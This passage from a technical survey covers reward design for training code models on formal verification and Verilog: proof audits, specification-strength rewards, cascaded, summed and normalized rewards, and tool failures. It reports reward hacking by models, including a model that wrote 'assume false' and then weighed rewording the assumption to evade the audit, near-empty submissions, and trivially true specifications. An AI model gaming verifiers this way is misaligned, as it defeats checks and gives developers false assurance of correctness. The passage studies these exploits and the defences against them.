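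An audit runs two checks on each submission. The *specification check* extracts the specification from the submitted program and compares it with the original clause by clause. Formatting may change, but the submission fails if any clause is added, dropped, weakened or strengthened. The *proof check* searches for assumptions, axioms, lemmas without proofs and directives that switch off verification, and permits only those that were already in the task.

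The score of a submission is

s = Ω − 1.0 × [specification changed] − 3.0 × [proof check failed] + 2.0 × [verified and audit passed]

Each bracket is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. In the printed formula, the bonus depends only on the proof check, but in the paper's text and logged scores, it also requires that the specification be unchanged.

| Submission | Ω | Penalty | Bonus | Score |
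|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full proof | 1.0 | 0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Honest partial proof | 0.667 | 0 | 0 | 0.667 |
| Proof of an altered specification | 0.4 | −1.0 | 0 | −0.6 |
| Proof that assumes its conclusion | 1.0 | −3.0 | 0 | −2.0 |

The first three scores appear in the printed conversations. The altered specification came from a model that submitted an almost empty file, and Dafny reported success because there was nothing left to prove.

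In another conversation, the task was to find a whole number whose square lies strictly between x and y whenever y − x is more than 2. No such number exists for x = 4 and y = 8, so no correct program was possible and no honest submission could have earned the bonus. The model noticed this and wrote `assume false`, which led Dafny to report every obligation as proved. The submission also dropped part of the original specification, so it received both penalties and scored −3.0. In its next turn, the model considered whether a differently worded assumption would get past the check.

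A conversation that ends without a submission scores −1.5. Ma and colleagues describe this as better than the score for any dishonest attempt, but a program with an altered specification scores between −1 and 0. If all the other rollouts in a group submit nothing, GRPO will reinforce the altered specification.

The proof check has a more basic limit because it relies on a list of forbidden constructs and misses anything not on the list, whereas the specification check has an exact target. Within those limits, the audit seems to have worked. At the start of training on DafnyBench, between 10% and 45% of submissions failed it, depending on the model. For the largest model, the share fell almost to zero.

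### How much the models improved

Ma and colleagues tested the largest model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (35 billion parameters), on tasks kept out of training. They counted a task as solved only if the program passed both the verifier and the audit.

| Benchmark and task | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| DafnyBench, code generation | 66.1% | 93.5% |
| DafnyBench, annotation repair | 67.4% | 76.7% |
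| SWE-Proof, code generation | 56.3% | 100% |
| SWE-Proof, annotation repair | 3.1% | 68.8% |

On DafnyBench code generation, the result rose from 82 to 116 of 124 tasks (66.1% to 93.5%), while a pass-or-fail reward with otherwise identical settings reached only 71.0%. SWE-Proof consists of Nagini programs that model the behavior required by real changes to Python projects. Its median specification has 117 lines, compared with 16 for DafnyBench.

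The perfect score should be read with some caution. The paper reports 109 test tasks for SWE-Proof code generation, but no number of solved tasks out of 109 rounds to 56.3%. All four SWE-Proof percentages fit a total of 32 tasks, or a multiple of 32. If the total was 32, a model with a true success rate of 91% would still solve every task about one time in twenty. The researchers also ran the test tasks every five training steps and reported the best result, which makes all the figures after training somewhat too high.

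The trained model did better at writing a program and its proof than at proving an existing program. One likely reason is that when it writes the program, it can choose one that is easy to prove. For a task that asked for the square of n, it returned `n * n`, which needs no loop and no invariant. In annotation repair, it has to prove the loop it is given, and it remained well behind Claude Opus 4.7, which solved 95.4% of the DafnyBench repair tasks.

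The code generation results also come from two models used together. Ma and colleagues first trained a copy of the model on annotation repair and then froze it as a *proof specialist*. During code generation, the system scores each submission as written and again after the specialist has replaced its annotations, and keeps the better score. Without the specialist, the final results were 88.7% on DafnyBench and 87.5% on SWE-Proof. The DafnyBench difference is six tasks, based on one run with the specialist and one without, so it could be partly chance.

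The test conversations on DafnyBench give more direct evidence. In 165 of 1,589, the program failed with the main model's annotations but verified with the specialist's. In one of these, the unsorted-array task, the specialist added invariants to the correct nested loop, and the score rose from 0.667 to 3.0. With a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the specialist made no clear difference because it was itself too weak at proofs.

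The model trained on DafnyBench also improved at Verus, although its training included no Rust. It solved 34 of 93 code generation tasks, up from 16. Better handling of the conversation format can't explain the gain, because the share of turns that the system couldn't interpret rose from 51% to 70%. The model seems to have learned something general about writing provable programs. But the skill carried over only in part, since the same model solved 92.4% of a similar set of Dafny tasks, compared with 37% in Verus. On Verus annotation repair, it gained about three tasks out of 84, which is too small a change to count as evidence of improvement.

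### When the model writes the specification too

Ma and colleagues could compare each specification with an original, but most existing software has no formal specification, so other researchers have trained models to write one from the code. The verifier then checks whether the code satisfies the new specification, and the model can pass this check by writing a specification that requires very little of the code.

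In *Re:Form* (2025), Yan, Che and colleagues trained models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters to add specifications and invariants to Dafny programs. Most of the programs were automatic translations from Python, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written the reference specifications. At first, the models were rewarded for code that compiled and verified. They learned to leave out clauses that were hard to prove and to add clauses that are always true, such as `ensures 500 <= 5000` or a statement that a list has at least zero elements. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports similar exploits of weak specifications in another Dafny training run.

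Yan and colleagues therefore added a reward for specifications at least as strong as the reference. The verifier has to prove two implications:

1. reference precondition ⇒ new precondition
2. reference precondition ⇒ (new postcondition ⇒ reference postcondition)

The first implication ensures that the new specification covers every input that the reference covers, and the second ensures that it guarantees at least as much about the result. If the new specification of `Max` contained only the first postcondition, the second implication would fail, because 100 is at least as large as every element of 3, 1, 4 but is not one of them.

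The implication tests should be run alongside ordinary verification. The postcondition `false` implies every other postcondition, so it would pass the second test, but no program that finishes can satisfy it.

The table shows results on 512 programs kept out of training, with one attempt per program. It leaves out the versions of the strength reward to which Yan and colleagues added terms to encourage variety.

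| Model and training | Verified | At least as strong as the reference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B, imitation only | 33.6% | 18.0% |
| 0.5B, reward for verifying | 92.8% | 20.7% |
| 0.5B, strength reward added | 65.8% | 30.1% |
| 14B, imitation only | 62.9% | 34.2% |
| 14B, reward for verifying | 92.6% | 37.3% |
| 14B, strength reward added | 85.9% | 55.3% |

When models were rewarded only for writing specifications that verified, the smallest model matched the largest, which shows how little skill this takes. The strength reward lowered the verification rate but produced many more useful specifications.

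In one example, a program finds the position of a princess, marked `p`, in a square grid. The model trained only to verify wrote a specification guaranteeing that each coordinate would be at least −1 and less than the size of the grid. The specification from the model with the strength reward guaranteed that the position would contain a `p`, or that a result of (−1, −1) would mean the grid had none. This improved on the reference, which required every grid to contain a princess.

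### Testing a specification with wrong outputs

The strength reward needs a reference specification for every program, and it stops distinguishing between specifications once they are as strong as the reference. If the reference is weak, the model has no reason to go much further. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SpecRL*, replaced this all-or-nothing comparison with tests that a good specification should reject:

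1. A language model proposes inputs for the program.
2. The system runs the program on each input and records the real output.
3. The language model changes the output to a plausible wrong value.
4. The test asks whether the specification rules out the wrong value for that input.

Their example is a version of `Max` that returns −1 for an empty array:

| Input | Real output | Wrong output |
|---|---|---|
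| 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 | 5 | 14 |
| 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 | 5 | 100 |
| 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Empty array | −1 | 99 |

If a specification requires only a non-empty input array and a result at least as large as every element, it rejects the 3 but accepts the other three wrong outputs. If it also requires the result to be an element of the array, it rejects every wrong output except the last.

The reward is 0.05 if the system can find Dafny code in the response, plus 0.15 if the code compiles, 0.30 if it verifies, and up to 0.50 depending on the share of wrong outputs the specification rejects. Each stage requires the one before it. The two specifications above would score 0.625 and 0.875.

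Specifications such as `ensures true` or `requires false` earn 0, as does any response that contains an `assume` statement or changes the program. Without this rule, an empty specification would earn 0.50 for verifying, while a serious attempt that compiled but failed to verify would earn 0.20. The rule works only for specifications that the system recognizes as empty. A postcondition that a list has at least zero elements also rejects no wrong outputs, but it would earn 0.50 if the system failed to recognize it as empty.

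Huang and colleagues started from the imitation-trained Re:Form models and tested on 232 longer programs held out of training. With eight attempts per program, the 7-billion-parameter model verified 11.2% of them (26 programs) before reinforcement learning and 16.8% (39 programs) afterwards. The average share of wrong outputs that its specifications rejected rose from 21.4% to 27.0%. The paper's headline figures of 50% and 26% are relative gains. Training the same starting model with a reward based on Re:Form's led to 14.2% of programs verified and 20.0% of wrong outputs rejected.

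They attribute the higher verification rate to how verifiers treat method calls. When one method calls another, the verifier uses only the called method's specification, not its code. A weak specification for `Max` can therefore make it impossible to verify a correct program that calls `Max`.

An experiment with a smaller model shows that the reward needs both of its main parts, the tests and the verification stage. Removing the tests lowered the share of wrong outputs rejected from 22.2% to 19.1% per attempt. Removing the verification stage raised it to 29.4%, but fewer programs passed verification than before reinforcement learning. A specification can easily reject wrong outputs if it doesn't have to accept the program's real behavior.

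Each program has only about 12 tests, chosen by a language model, so a specification can reject all the wrong outputs they include and still allow others. The system also has to run each specification as code, which excludes programs whose specifications can't be run.

A bigger limitation of both projects is that they judge a specification by the program it describes. If `Max` had a bug that made it ignore the last element, the highest-scoring specification would describe the largest of the other elements. A specification that stated the intended behavior would fail to verify and lose most of the reward. Yan and colleagues tried their trained model on six small programs with mistakes or unstated assumptions. In three cases it wrote conditions that the program didn't meet, so Dafny rejected the program. Such a rejection helps a programmer find bugs, but the training reward would have counted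 it as a failure.

### What a proof takes on trust

A proof moves the question of whether a program is right to a smaller set of things that someone still has to trust.

*Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) describes proofs that Rust code correctly implements cryptographic standards. People still have to review and test the formal version of each standard, because no tool can prove that it matches the published text. The proofs don't establish that the code takes the same time whatever the secret key, though it is written to do so to stop attackers from learning the key by timing it.

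Yan and colleagues write that Dafny's verifier sometimes fails to confirm a valid specification but will never accept an invalid one, which is how it is meant to work. *Verified VCG and Verified Compiler for Dafny* (Nezamabadi, Myreen and Tan, 2025) points out that nobody has proved either the verifier or Dafny's compiler correct, and that both have had bugs that undermine their guarantees. An ordinary programmer is unlikely to run into such a bug, but a model in training makes many thousands of attempts, and training reinforces whatever the verifier accepts. Nezamabadi and colleagues built a verifier and a compiler for part of the language and proved both correct.

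Another way to reduce the risk is to check the solver's work. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes small verified programs that check a certificate for each of the solver's answers, so that nobody has to trust the solver. Verus users would still have to trust the standard library, the Rust compiler and the part of Verus that translates Rust into logic.

Dafny's verifier checks the source code, but a computer runs what the compiler produces from it. According to the Dafny reference manual, the compiler can translate verified programs into languages such as C#, Java and Go. Programs can also call code written in those languages through handwritten declarations. Dafny doesn't verify this outside code, so a mistake in it can make a fully proved program fail.

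**The model of the environment.** A proof about a running program depends on a mathematical description of the machine and operating system. *Pre-QED* (2026) describes proofs that programs finish without memory errors for every input smaller than 64 MB. These proofs hold only if the formal descriptions of a RISC-V processor and of single-threaded Linux processes match the real ones. The proofs in SWE-Proof are further removed from the real software, because they are about Nagini programs that only represent how a Python project should behave. A code model can prove such a program correct and still write a faulty change to the project itself, so Ma and colleagues tested those changes separately.

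## Combining the checks into one reward

GRPO requires a single advantage for each rollout, but a compiler, an interface check, a test bench and a solver can each return a different result for the same Verilog design. The rule for combining these results determines how much reward designs with different kinds of errors receive.

One group of six attempts at the four-bit counter is enough to compare the common rules. Two don't compile, two compile but have the wrong ports, one has the right ports but raises `full` at 14 instead of 15, and one is correct.

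### All or nothing

CodeV-R1 uses the simplest rule. Zhu and colleagues give a response 1 if it has the required format and its design matches the reference in every comparison the test bench makes:

R = [format correct] × [no mismatches]

Each bracket is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. In the example group, the correct design gets an advantage of +2.24 and the other five get −0.45 each. The update discourages a counter with one wrong constant as much as one with a missing semicolon.

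The test bench also calculates an error rate, which is the share of comparisons in which the outputs differ. The reward doesn't use this number to rank wrong designs because the ranking would often mislead. The counter that raises `full` at 14 differs from the reference in two of every 16 cycles, at 14 and at 15. A counter whose `full` output is stuck at 0 differs in only one, so it would score higher even though one of its outputs does nothing.

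Under the all-or-nothing rule, the model learns nothing from a group without a correct design. Other rules avoid this with *partial credit*, a reward above the minimum for a program that isn't fully correct.

### A cascade with rising levels

A *cascade* is an ordered series of checks in which a program must pass one stage to reach the next. EARL's reward rises with each stage, as Shi and Gao describe it:

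1. Icarus Verilog compiles the design. If this fails, the reward is 0 and checking stops.
2. A script compares the module name and port declarations with the specification. A partial match earns an intermediate reward, and a full match earns more.
3. EQY compares the design with the reference. An equivalent design earns the maximum, and a "near-miss" earns slightly less.

The paper doesn't give enough detail to reproduce this reward. It gives no numbers for the levels and doesn't define a near-miss. It is also inconsistent about the functional signal, which comes from test-bench outcomes in the list of contributions but from the equivalence check in the method section. The difference matters because a test bench mostly errs by accepting wrong designs, while an equivalence check mostly errs by rejecting correct ones.

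The following table uses illustrative levels of 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 1 for the example group.

| Design | All-or-nothing advantage | Cascade reward | Cascade advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't compile (two) | −0.45 | 0 | −0.91 |
| Wrong ports (two) | −0.45 | 0.2 | −0.33 |
| Right ports, wrong logic | −0.45 | 0.5 | +0.53 |
| Correct | +2.24 | 1 | +1.96 |

The cascade distinguishes between the wrong designs, as intended, but it also makes the model more likely to produce one of them. The counter with the wrong constant gets a positive advantage because its reward of 0.5 is above the group's mean of 0.32.

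Now suppose a second design with wrong logic replaces the correct one. The mean falls to 0.23, and both wrong-logic designs get +1.30. With an all-or-nothing reward, this group would produce no update.

Lowering the reward levels solves only part of the problem. If a design with wrong logic received 0.25 instead of 0.5, it would fall just below the mean of the first group and get a small negative advantage. In the second group, the two designs with wrong logic would still get an advantage of +0.93, and those with wrong ports would get +0.46. When no rollout in a group is correct but the rewards differ, the highest-scoring wrong designs are above the mean, so a cascade reinforces them.

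This may help a weak model, since a counter with the right ports is closer to a working one than code that doesn't compile. Experiments are needed to find out whether it leads to more correct designs in the end.

The "slightly lower" reward for near-misses would have a stronger effect. If the wrong-logic design in the first group counted as a near-miss and earned 0.9, it would get +1.26, while the correct design would get only +1.50.

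There are ways to define a near-miss, but they have the same weakness as the error rate. EQY splits designs into partitions, so a script could score a design by the share of partitions that EQY proves equivalent. The processor with the faulty shifter described earlier would then score 43 out of 44, although it computes wrong results. For hardware assertions, Zou and colleagues use logical implication. In their GRPO runs, an assertion earned 1 if it was equivalent to the reference, 0.6 if it was weaker (the reference implied it, but not the reverse), and 0.4 if it was stronger. This definition has a clear meaning for assertions, but when two circuits should compute the same output, one usually isn't weaker or stronger than the other in this sense.

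### Which groups to keep

Many training systems skip groups that would produce no update and sample new ones. Shi and Gao say they want to skip groups in which every rollout passes or every rollout fails. Their formula instead keeps a group only if at least one rollout, but not all, has a reward above 0.

With partial credit, a group can meet the second condition for skipping even when its rewards differ. If all six designs compile and at least partly match the interface, every reward is above 0 and the formula drops the group, even if one design is correct and five are wrong. This becomes more common as the model learns to write valid code. If 95% of rollouts earn a reward above 0, the formula drops about 74% of groups of six. The program may use a different condition, but someone who implements the printed one would discard much of the most useful data.

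Zhu and colleagues instead count correct designs, and keep a group if it contains both correct and wrong ones. In a cascade, this condition would keep the first example group and drop the second, so a wrong design would never be the best in a kept group. Partial credit would also have no effect in groups with no correct design, which are the groups for which developers usually introduce it. ChipSeek skips a group only if all its responses have identical rewards, which is the safest condition when every difference in reward is supposed to count.

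Partial credit also makes training curves harder to interpret. With the illustrative levels, an average reward of 0.5 could mean that half the designs are correct and the rest don't compile, or that every design has the right ports and wrong logic. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* used a staged reward for Dafny programs, with some credit for code that builds but doesn't verify. In its first run, the average reward on validation tasks rose from 0.022 to 0.539. The paper warns that this measures general progress with the verifier rather than verified correctness alone. A training log should therefore include the pass rate of each check alongside the combined reward.

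### Adding the rewards up

RTLSeek, whose model writes several designs in one response, adds its signals directly. Zhang and colleagues define the reward for the response as

R = R_syntax + R_function + R_diversity + R_context

The first term is 1 if any of the designs parses, and the second is 1 if any passes the test bench. The diversity term counts the structurally different designs that parse and adds the number that pass the test bench, so a correct design counts twice.

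Consider two responses, leaving out the context term for now:

| Response | Syntax | Function | Diversity | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One correct design | 1 | 1 | 1 + 1 | 4 |
| Four different designs that parse, none correct | 1 | 0 | 4 + 0 | 5 |

The response without a working circuit scores higher, and the context term widens the gap. This term adds or subtracts 0.5 for the format, and adds or subtracts another amount that depends on the length of the reasoning. The second amount is added if the other three terms total more than 4, and subtracted otherwise. With reasoning of average length and the right format, the correct design ends with 4 points and the four wrong ones with 6.

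A summed reward ranks correct programs first only if the reward for correctness is larger than any advantage a wrong program can gain on the other terms. *Signal Reshaping for GRPO in Weak-Feedback Agentic Code Repair* (2026) meets this condition. A patch earns 0.5 if the software compiles and another 0.5 if a language model judges that it has the same meaning as the real fix. A correct patch also compiles, so a wrong one can't gain an advantage by compiling. A patch that only comments out the faulty line can compile, but it earns at most 0.5 if the judge recognizes that it isn't a fix. It can still get the highest reward in a group with no correct patch, as in a cascade.

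RTLSeek's results show both the benefit and the risk of rewarding volume. Its second training stage used tasks without test benches, so the reward covered only parsing and variety. The number of designs per response on RTLLM rose from 1.15 to 4.14, but the share that worked stayed at 15%. After a third stage with test benches, the model wrote 3.22 designs per response and 40% of them worked. The functional signal was therefore strong enough to improve correctness despite the flaw in the sum. Zhang and colleagues also mention a dynamic weighting of variety and correctness in this stage but give no formula, so the actual reward may have ranked the two responses above differently.

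### Normalizing each signal before adding

A plain sum of rewards loses information when GRPO turns it into advantages. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2026) illustrates this with two rollouts and two rewards that are each 0 or 1. GRPO gives the rollouts the same pair of equal and opposite advantages whether their totals are 0 and 1 or 0 and 2, although the better rollout earns only one reward in the first case and both in the second.

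Their method, GDPO, first calculates a separate advantage for each signal k over the group, and only then adds them with weights:

A_k = (r_k − mean(r_k)) / std(r_k)

A = w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + …

A rollout that beats the other on both signals now gets twice the advantage of one that wins on only one. GDPO then normalizes these advantages over the whole batch of prompts, which keeps the update size stable as developers add signals. Some training runs failed to converge without this step.

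Normalizing each reward separately still misses some differences between rollouts. Liu and colleagues give a second example with three rollouts, where the first two earn only the first reward and the third earns only the second. Every rollout totals 1, so GRPO gives no update. GDPO with equal weights gives none either, because the advantages from the two rewards are opposites and cancel, although Liu and colleagues write that it would give one.

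A 1.5-billion-parameter model was trained on a tool-use task five times with each method. GDPO raised average accuracy from 30.2% to 32.8% and the share of correctly formatted answers from 76.3% to 80.7%. For a 3-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose by 1.7 points and the share of correctly formatted answers by 0.6 points.

They also tried a simpler change, subtracting the group's mean without dividing by the standard deviation, which in principle keeps small rewards small. The two wrong-logic designs in the second example group would get +0.27 instead of +1.30. In the tool-use task, however, the smaller model never learned the required format with this method, scoring 0% on format.

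### ChipSeek's falling weights

ChipSeek also normalizes each signal separately. Chen and colleagues then adjust the weight of the easier signals (format, syntax and synthesis) during training. At each step, they calculate the share of all rollouts in the batch that pass the check, and set

target weight = 1 − pass rate

The actual weight moves gradually toward this target, so that one unusual batch doesn't change it much. The weight on functional correctness stays fixed.

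In the example group, suppose only compilation and function count, and function has a weight of 1. Four of the six designs compile, so each gets +0.71 for syntax and the other two get −1.41. One design is correct, so it gets +2.24 for function and the other five get −0.45.

| Design | Total at syntax weight 1 | Total at syntax weight 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't compile (two) | −1.86 | −0.59 |
| Compiles but is wrong (three) | +0.26 | −0.38 |
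| Correct | +2.94 | +2.31 |

Early in training, when few programs compile, the reward encourages any program that does. Once most programs compile, it discourages those that are wrong. In this group, the change happens at a syntax weight of about 0.63.

Lowering the compile weight during training in a plain sum would have almost the same effect here. With 0.1 for compiling and 1 for working, a design that compiles but is wrong gets an advantage of −0.34. The methods differ when no design is correct. In the earlier example, where four of six designs compiled and none worked, a plain sum gave each of the four +0.71 whatever the weight. ChipSeek applies the weight after normalizing, so each gets only +0.07. This fixes most of the problem that lower reward levels couldn't fix in the cascade. GDPO's extra normalization over the batch would scale the +0.07 back up only if the whole batch had no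 correct designs.

Chen and colleagues tested both parts of the method on RTLLM v2.0. Pass@5 was 84.1% for the complete system, 78.1% when they added the rewards before normalizing, and 72.5% when they kept the weights of the easier signals constant. With 44 designs, the first drop amounts to two or three designs and the second to about five. They report only one result per setting and do not give the value of the constant weights.

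In their earlier experiment, removing the syntax reward completely barely changed how many designs worked. Together with the large drop under constant weights, this suggests that a syntax reward helps little when its weight fades and may do harm when the weight is held constant.

### Making an easy reward depend on a hard one

Weights are an unreliable way to set priorities when one reward is much easier to earn than another. Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with one reward for a correct answer and one for staying under 4,000 tokens. When they trained a smaller model, the length reward reached its maximum within about 100 steps, while correctness fell at first. Halving the weight of the length reward hardly changed the 7-billion-parameter model's behavior, and only a weight of a quarter had a clear effect.

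A *gate* worked better. With a gate, the easy reward counts only if the hard one reaches a threshold:

r_easy = r_easy if r_hard ≥ t, otherwise 0

With the gate, an answer earned the length reward only if it was also correct. Before this training, the model solved 55.4% of the AIME competition problems. GDPO without the gate lowered this to 53.1%. GDPO with the gate raised it to 57.7%, but 12.3% of answers were too long, up from 0.2%. On the other four benchmarks, the gate changed accuracy by 0 to 1.9 points.

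A gate that gives the compile reward only to correct programs would just create a second reward for correctness, because every correct program compiles. Gates are better suited to qualities that matter only in a program that works, such as speed or brevity.

Liu and colleagues also trained a model to write code. The main reward was the share of tests passed. In some runs they added an easier reward, this time without a gate, for code that compiled and ran without crashing. The table shows the effect of adding this second reward under GDPO.

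| Benchmark | Tests passed | Programs that crashed or didn't compile |
|---|---|---|
| APPS | 68.3% → 67.8% | 23.5% → 18.8% |
| CodeContests | 65.8% → 65.6% | 13.2% → 2.5% |
| Codeforces | 71.2% → 69.4% | 5.6% → 1.8% |
| TACO | 48.4% → 45.1% | 36.2% → 28.0% |

With the extra reward for running without errors, the model crashed less often on every benchmark, but it passed slightly fewer tests. Under ordinary GRPO, adding the same reward raised the share of tests passed by 0.9 to 2.4 points on three of the four benchmarks and lowered it by 0.7 on TACO. It is easier to write a program that runs without an error than one that gives the right answer, and these results give little reason to expect that rewarding error-free runs will reliably produce correct programs.

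In hardware, the signals that usually count only after a design passes earlier checks are power consumption, delay and chip area. ChipSeek measures them only for designs that have passed the test bench and synthesis. *Pareto-Optimal RTL Code Generation via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models* (Takeshita, Uebayashi and colleagues, 2026) gives a design 0 if it fails its test bench. If it passes, it gets 1 plus an amount for how far it extends the best trade-offs found so far between the three. Without such a requirement, an empty module would be hard to beat, since it takes up almost no area and uses almost no power.

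### Graded and binary rewards in iCoder

iCoder's reward for Verilog is binary, but its reward for GPU programs is graded because working programs also differ in speed. Yang and colleagues use these levels:

| Result | Reward |
|---|---|
| Correct, with a speedup above 1.05 | 1.0 |
| Correct | 0.5 |
| Compiles but gives wrong results | 0.2 |
| Doesn't compile | 0.05 |
| Avoids the required computation | 0 |

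The GPU levels put every correct program above every incorrect one, but GRPO uses only the differences within a group. If all six programs are correct and three are fast, the fast ones get an advantage of +1 and the slow ones −1, so the update makes three correct programs less likely. That is reasonable if the aim is speed and the model already solves the task reliably. The result is odd at the bottom of the scale. If five programs avoid the computation and the sixth doesn't compile, the sixth gets an advantage of +2.24 because its reward is 0.05 higher. A level added only to rank one kind of failure slightly above another can therefore determine the whole update.

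### Rollouts without a verdict

A check sometimes returns no result because the compiler crashes, the graphics processor fails, or a request to the test server gets lost. Yang and colleagues retry such a rollout and record −1 if there is still no result. The −1 only marks a missing result, and training must not use it as a reward.

Their formula leaves the marked rollouts out of the group's statistics. Let m be 1 for a judged rollout and 0 for an unjudged one, and let N be the number of judged rollouts in the group:

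μ = Σ mᵢrᵢ / N

σ² = Σ mᵢ(rᵢ − μ)² / (N − 1)

Aᵢ = mᵢ(rᵢ − μ) / (σ + ε)

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. If N is 0 or 1, all advantages are 0. The training loss is also averaged over judged rollouts only.

It may seem simpler to replace the missing reward with a number. Suppose a group has two correct designs, three wrong ones and one without a verdict. The table compares the options, using the same standard deviation as in the earlier examples. (Dividing by N − 1, as Yang and colleagues do, makes the values slightly smaller.)

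| Treatment of the missing verdict | Correct | Wrong | Unjudged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it out | +1.22 | −0.82 | None |
| Count it as 0 | +1.41 | −0.71 | −0.71 |
| Use the group's mean, 0.4 | +1.34 | −0.89 | 0 |
| Use −1 as a real reward | +1.21 | −0.24 | −1.70 |

Counting a tool failure as a reward of 0 penalizes a design that may be correct. If the tools fail more often on one kind of task, training keeps penalizing the model's work on that kind of task, and the log looks as if the model can't do it.

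Replacing a missing verdict with the group's mean gives the unjudged rollout an advantage of 0, but it also lowers the standard deviation, which makes the advantages of all the other rollouts larger. In a group of six, one missing verdict increases them by about 10%. If four verdicts are missing and the other two are one pass and one failure, the advantages are ±1.73 instead of ±1. The groups with the most broken checks would then produce the largest updates per judged rollout.

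Using −1 as a reward is worst. The update mainly discourages the unjudged design, and the designs that really failed get off lightly.

If leaving out rollouts reduces a group to two or three verdicts, the group gives a poor estimate of what is normal for the task. Yang and colleagues therefore follow a procedure that stops training when too many rollouts lack a verdict. At that point, someone should repair the tools rather than rely on the formula, which would hide the problem.

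### What the checks cost

Some checks take far longer than others. Compiling a small design typically takes a fraction of a second, and CodeV-R1's test bench takes about two seconds. The EQY check of a small processor described earlier took 18 seconds. To estimate power, delay and area, tools must synthesize the circuit and lay it out on a chip. Takeshita and colleagues report that this takes minutes to hours per design.

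A cascade saves time because most of the slow checks never run. For three checks, the average time per rollout is

c₁ + p₁c₂ + p₂c₃

where c₁, c₂ and c₃ are the times for each check, p₁ is the share of designs that pass the first, and p₂ is the share that pass the first two. Suppose compiling takes 0.1 seconds, simulation 2 seconds and layout 2 minutes. ChipSeek checks 256 rollouts per step, from 32 prompts with eight responses each. If 32 processes run in parallel, running every check on every rollout takes about 16 minutes. If four in six designs compile and one in six is correct, as in the example group, the cascade needs about three.

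This saving shrinks as the model improves. Once 90% of designs compile and 70% are correct, the same cascade takes about 11 minutes per step, because far more designs reach the layout stage. An estimate based on step times at the start of training can therefore be too low for the whole run.

In ChipSeek, cutting the time spent calculating rewards by 93.5% shortened each training step by 81.6%. If the whole saving came from the reward calculation, that calculation took up about 87% of each step before the cut and about 31% afterwards. The paper doesn't separate the effect of stopping early from that of running tools in parallel, and it still lists reward evaluation time as a limitation.

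Running the checks from fastest to slowest is usually right, but the best order also depends on how often designs fail each one. If two checks can run in either order and their failures are independent, the one with the lower ratio of running time to failure rate should run first. A one-second check that rejects 1% of designs should run after a ten-second check that rejects half of them, because the one-second check takes 100 seconds per rejected design and the ten-second check takes 20.

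When a check is too slow even for the designs that reach it, a prediction can replace it. *AutoC2V* (2026) trains a model to translate C++ into efficient Verilog. Synthesizing every rollout would have been too slow, so a second neural network, trained on synthesized designs, predicts the synthesis results from the Verilog text. Only designs that pass the functional check get a predicted score, and all others get 0. An error in the second network can therefore change the ranking of designs that passed, but it can't rank a failed design above them.

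## Learning when few attempts pass

Ordering the checks well saves compute, but it can't help with a task on which every rollout fails, because GRPO learns nothing from equal rewards. If each of n rollouts passes with probability p, the chance that a group contains both passes and failures is

1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

With eight rollouts, the chance of getting both passes and failures is 99% when the success rate p is 0.5, 83% when it is 0.2, 34% when it is 0.05 and 8% when it is 0.01. *DRIFT* (2026) uses the formula for this chance to identify 0.2 to 0.8 as the range of success rates in which GRPO reliably gets a signal. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) calls the problems for which a group almost never contains a correct solution the "dead zone". Ordinary GRPO solved only about 35% of that paper's hard problems within 16 attempts.

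A rare pass has an advantage of √((1 − p)/p), where p is now the share of the group that passed. The advantage rises from +2.24 for one pass in six to +3.87 for one in sixteen.

### Rewarding the share of tests passed

An obvious remedy is to replace the pass-or-fail reward with the fraction of unit tests that a program passes. Li, Liu and colleagues compared the two rewards in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (May 2026), holding all other settings constant. They trained three models on 3,521 Python contest problems for 768 steps, with 64 problems per step and 16 rollouts per problem, and tested them on 403 other problems. They used GRPO and, for one model, also RLOO, which subtracts the average reward of the other rollouts from each rollout's reward but, unlike GRPO, doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

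| Model and algorithm | Pass@1, pass-or-fail | Pass@1, share of tests | Pass@16, pass-or-fail | Pass@16, share of tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6% | 40.9% | 57.6% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0% | 40.8% | 58.8% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4% | 44.2% | 59.1% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9% | 22.8% | 30.5% | 28.8% |

In the first row's experiment, the model learned faster at the start when it earned credit for each test it passed, but the pass-or-fail run caught up. The early lead was smaller under RLOO. Li and colleagues suggest that GRPO had magnified small differences between failing programs by dividing by the standard deviation. This explanation is plausible but untested.

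Neither reward is consistently better on pass@1. Pass@16 is lower with partial credit in all four comparisons, by about two points, or roughly eight problems. The agreement between the rows is suggestive, but they share one test set. In the first row, 15 test problems were solved only with pass-or-fail rewards and 8 only with partial credit, a difference that could be due to chance.

If partial credit helped a model learn to solve problems that it couldn't learn to solve from pass-or-fail rewards, the gain should appear on the training problems. The first model solved 45 of those problems only with partial credit and 52 only with pass-or-fail. The two runs had the same result on the other 97%.

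Two refinements did no better. Giving harder tests more weight gave a pass@1 of 40.4%. Using partial credit for the first 256 steps and pass-or-fail afterwards gave 40.6%, the same as pass-or-fail throughout. *Beyond Binary* (2026) similarly found that, when models could revise their programs over several turns, those rewarded only for the share of tests passed did worse than those rewarded on pass-or-fail, especially on harder benchmarks. This was true whether the share was raw or weighted by difficulty. The paper's own method did better by calibrating the weights further and combining credit for each turn with a reward for the whole attempt. This suggests that how partial credit is scaled matters, as well as whether it is given.

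### Why more passed tests may not mean progress

In Li and colleagues' runs, 77.5% of the groups whose rewards differed at all contained at least three different values. The partial credit therefore wasn't too sparse to be useful, so the researchers asked which way the updates pushed the model.

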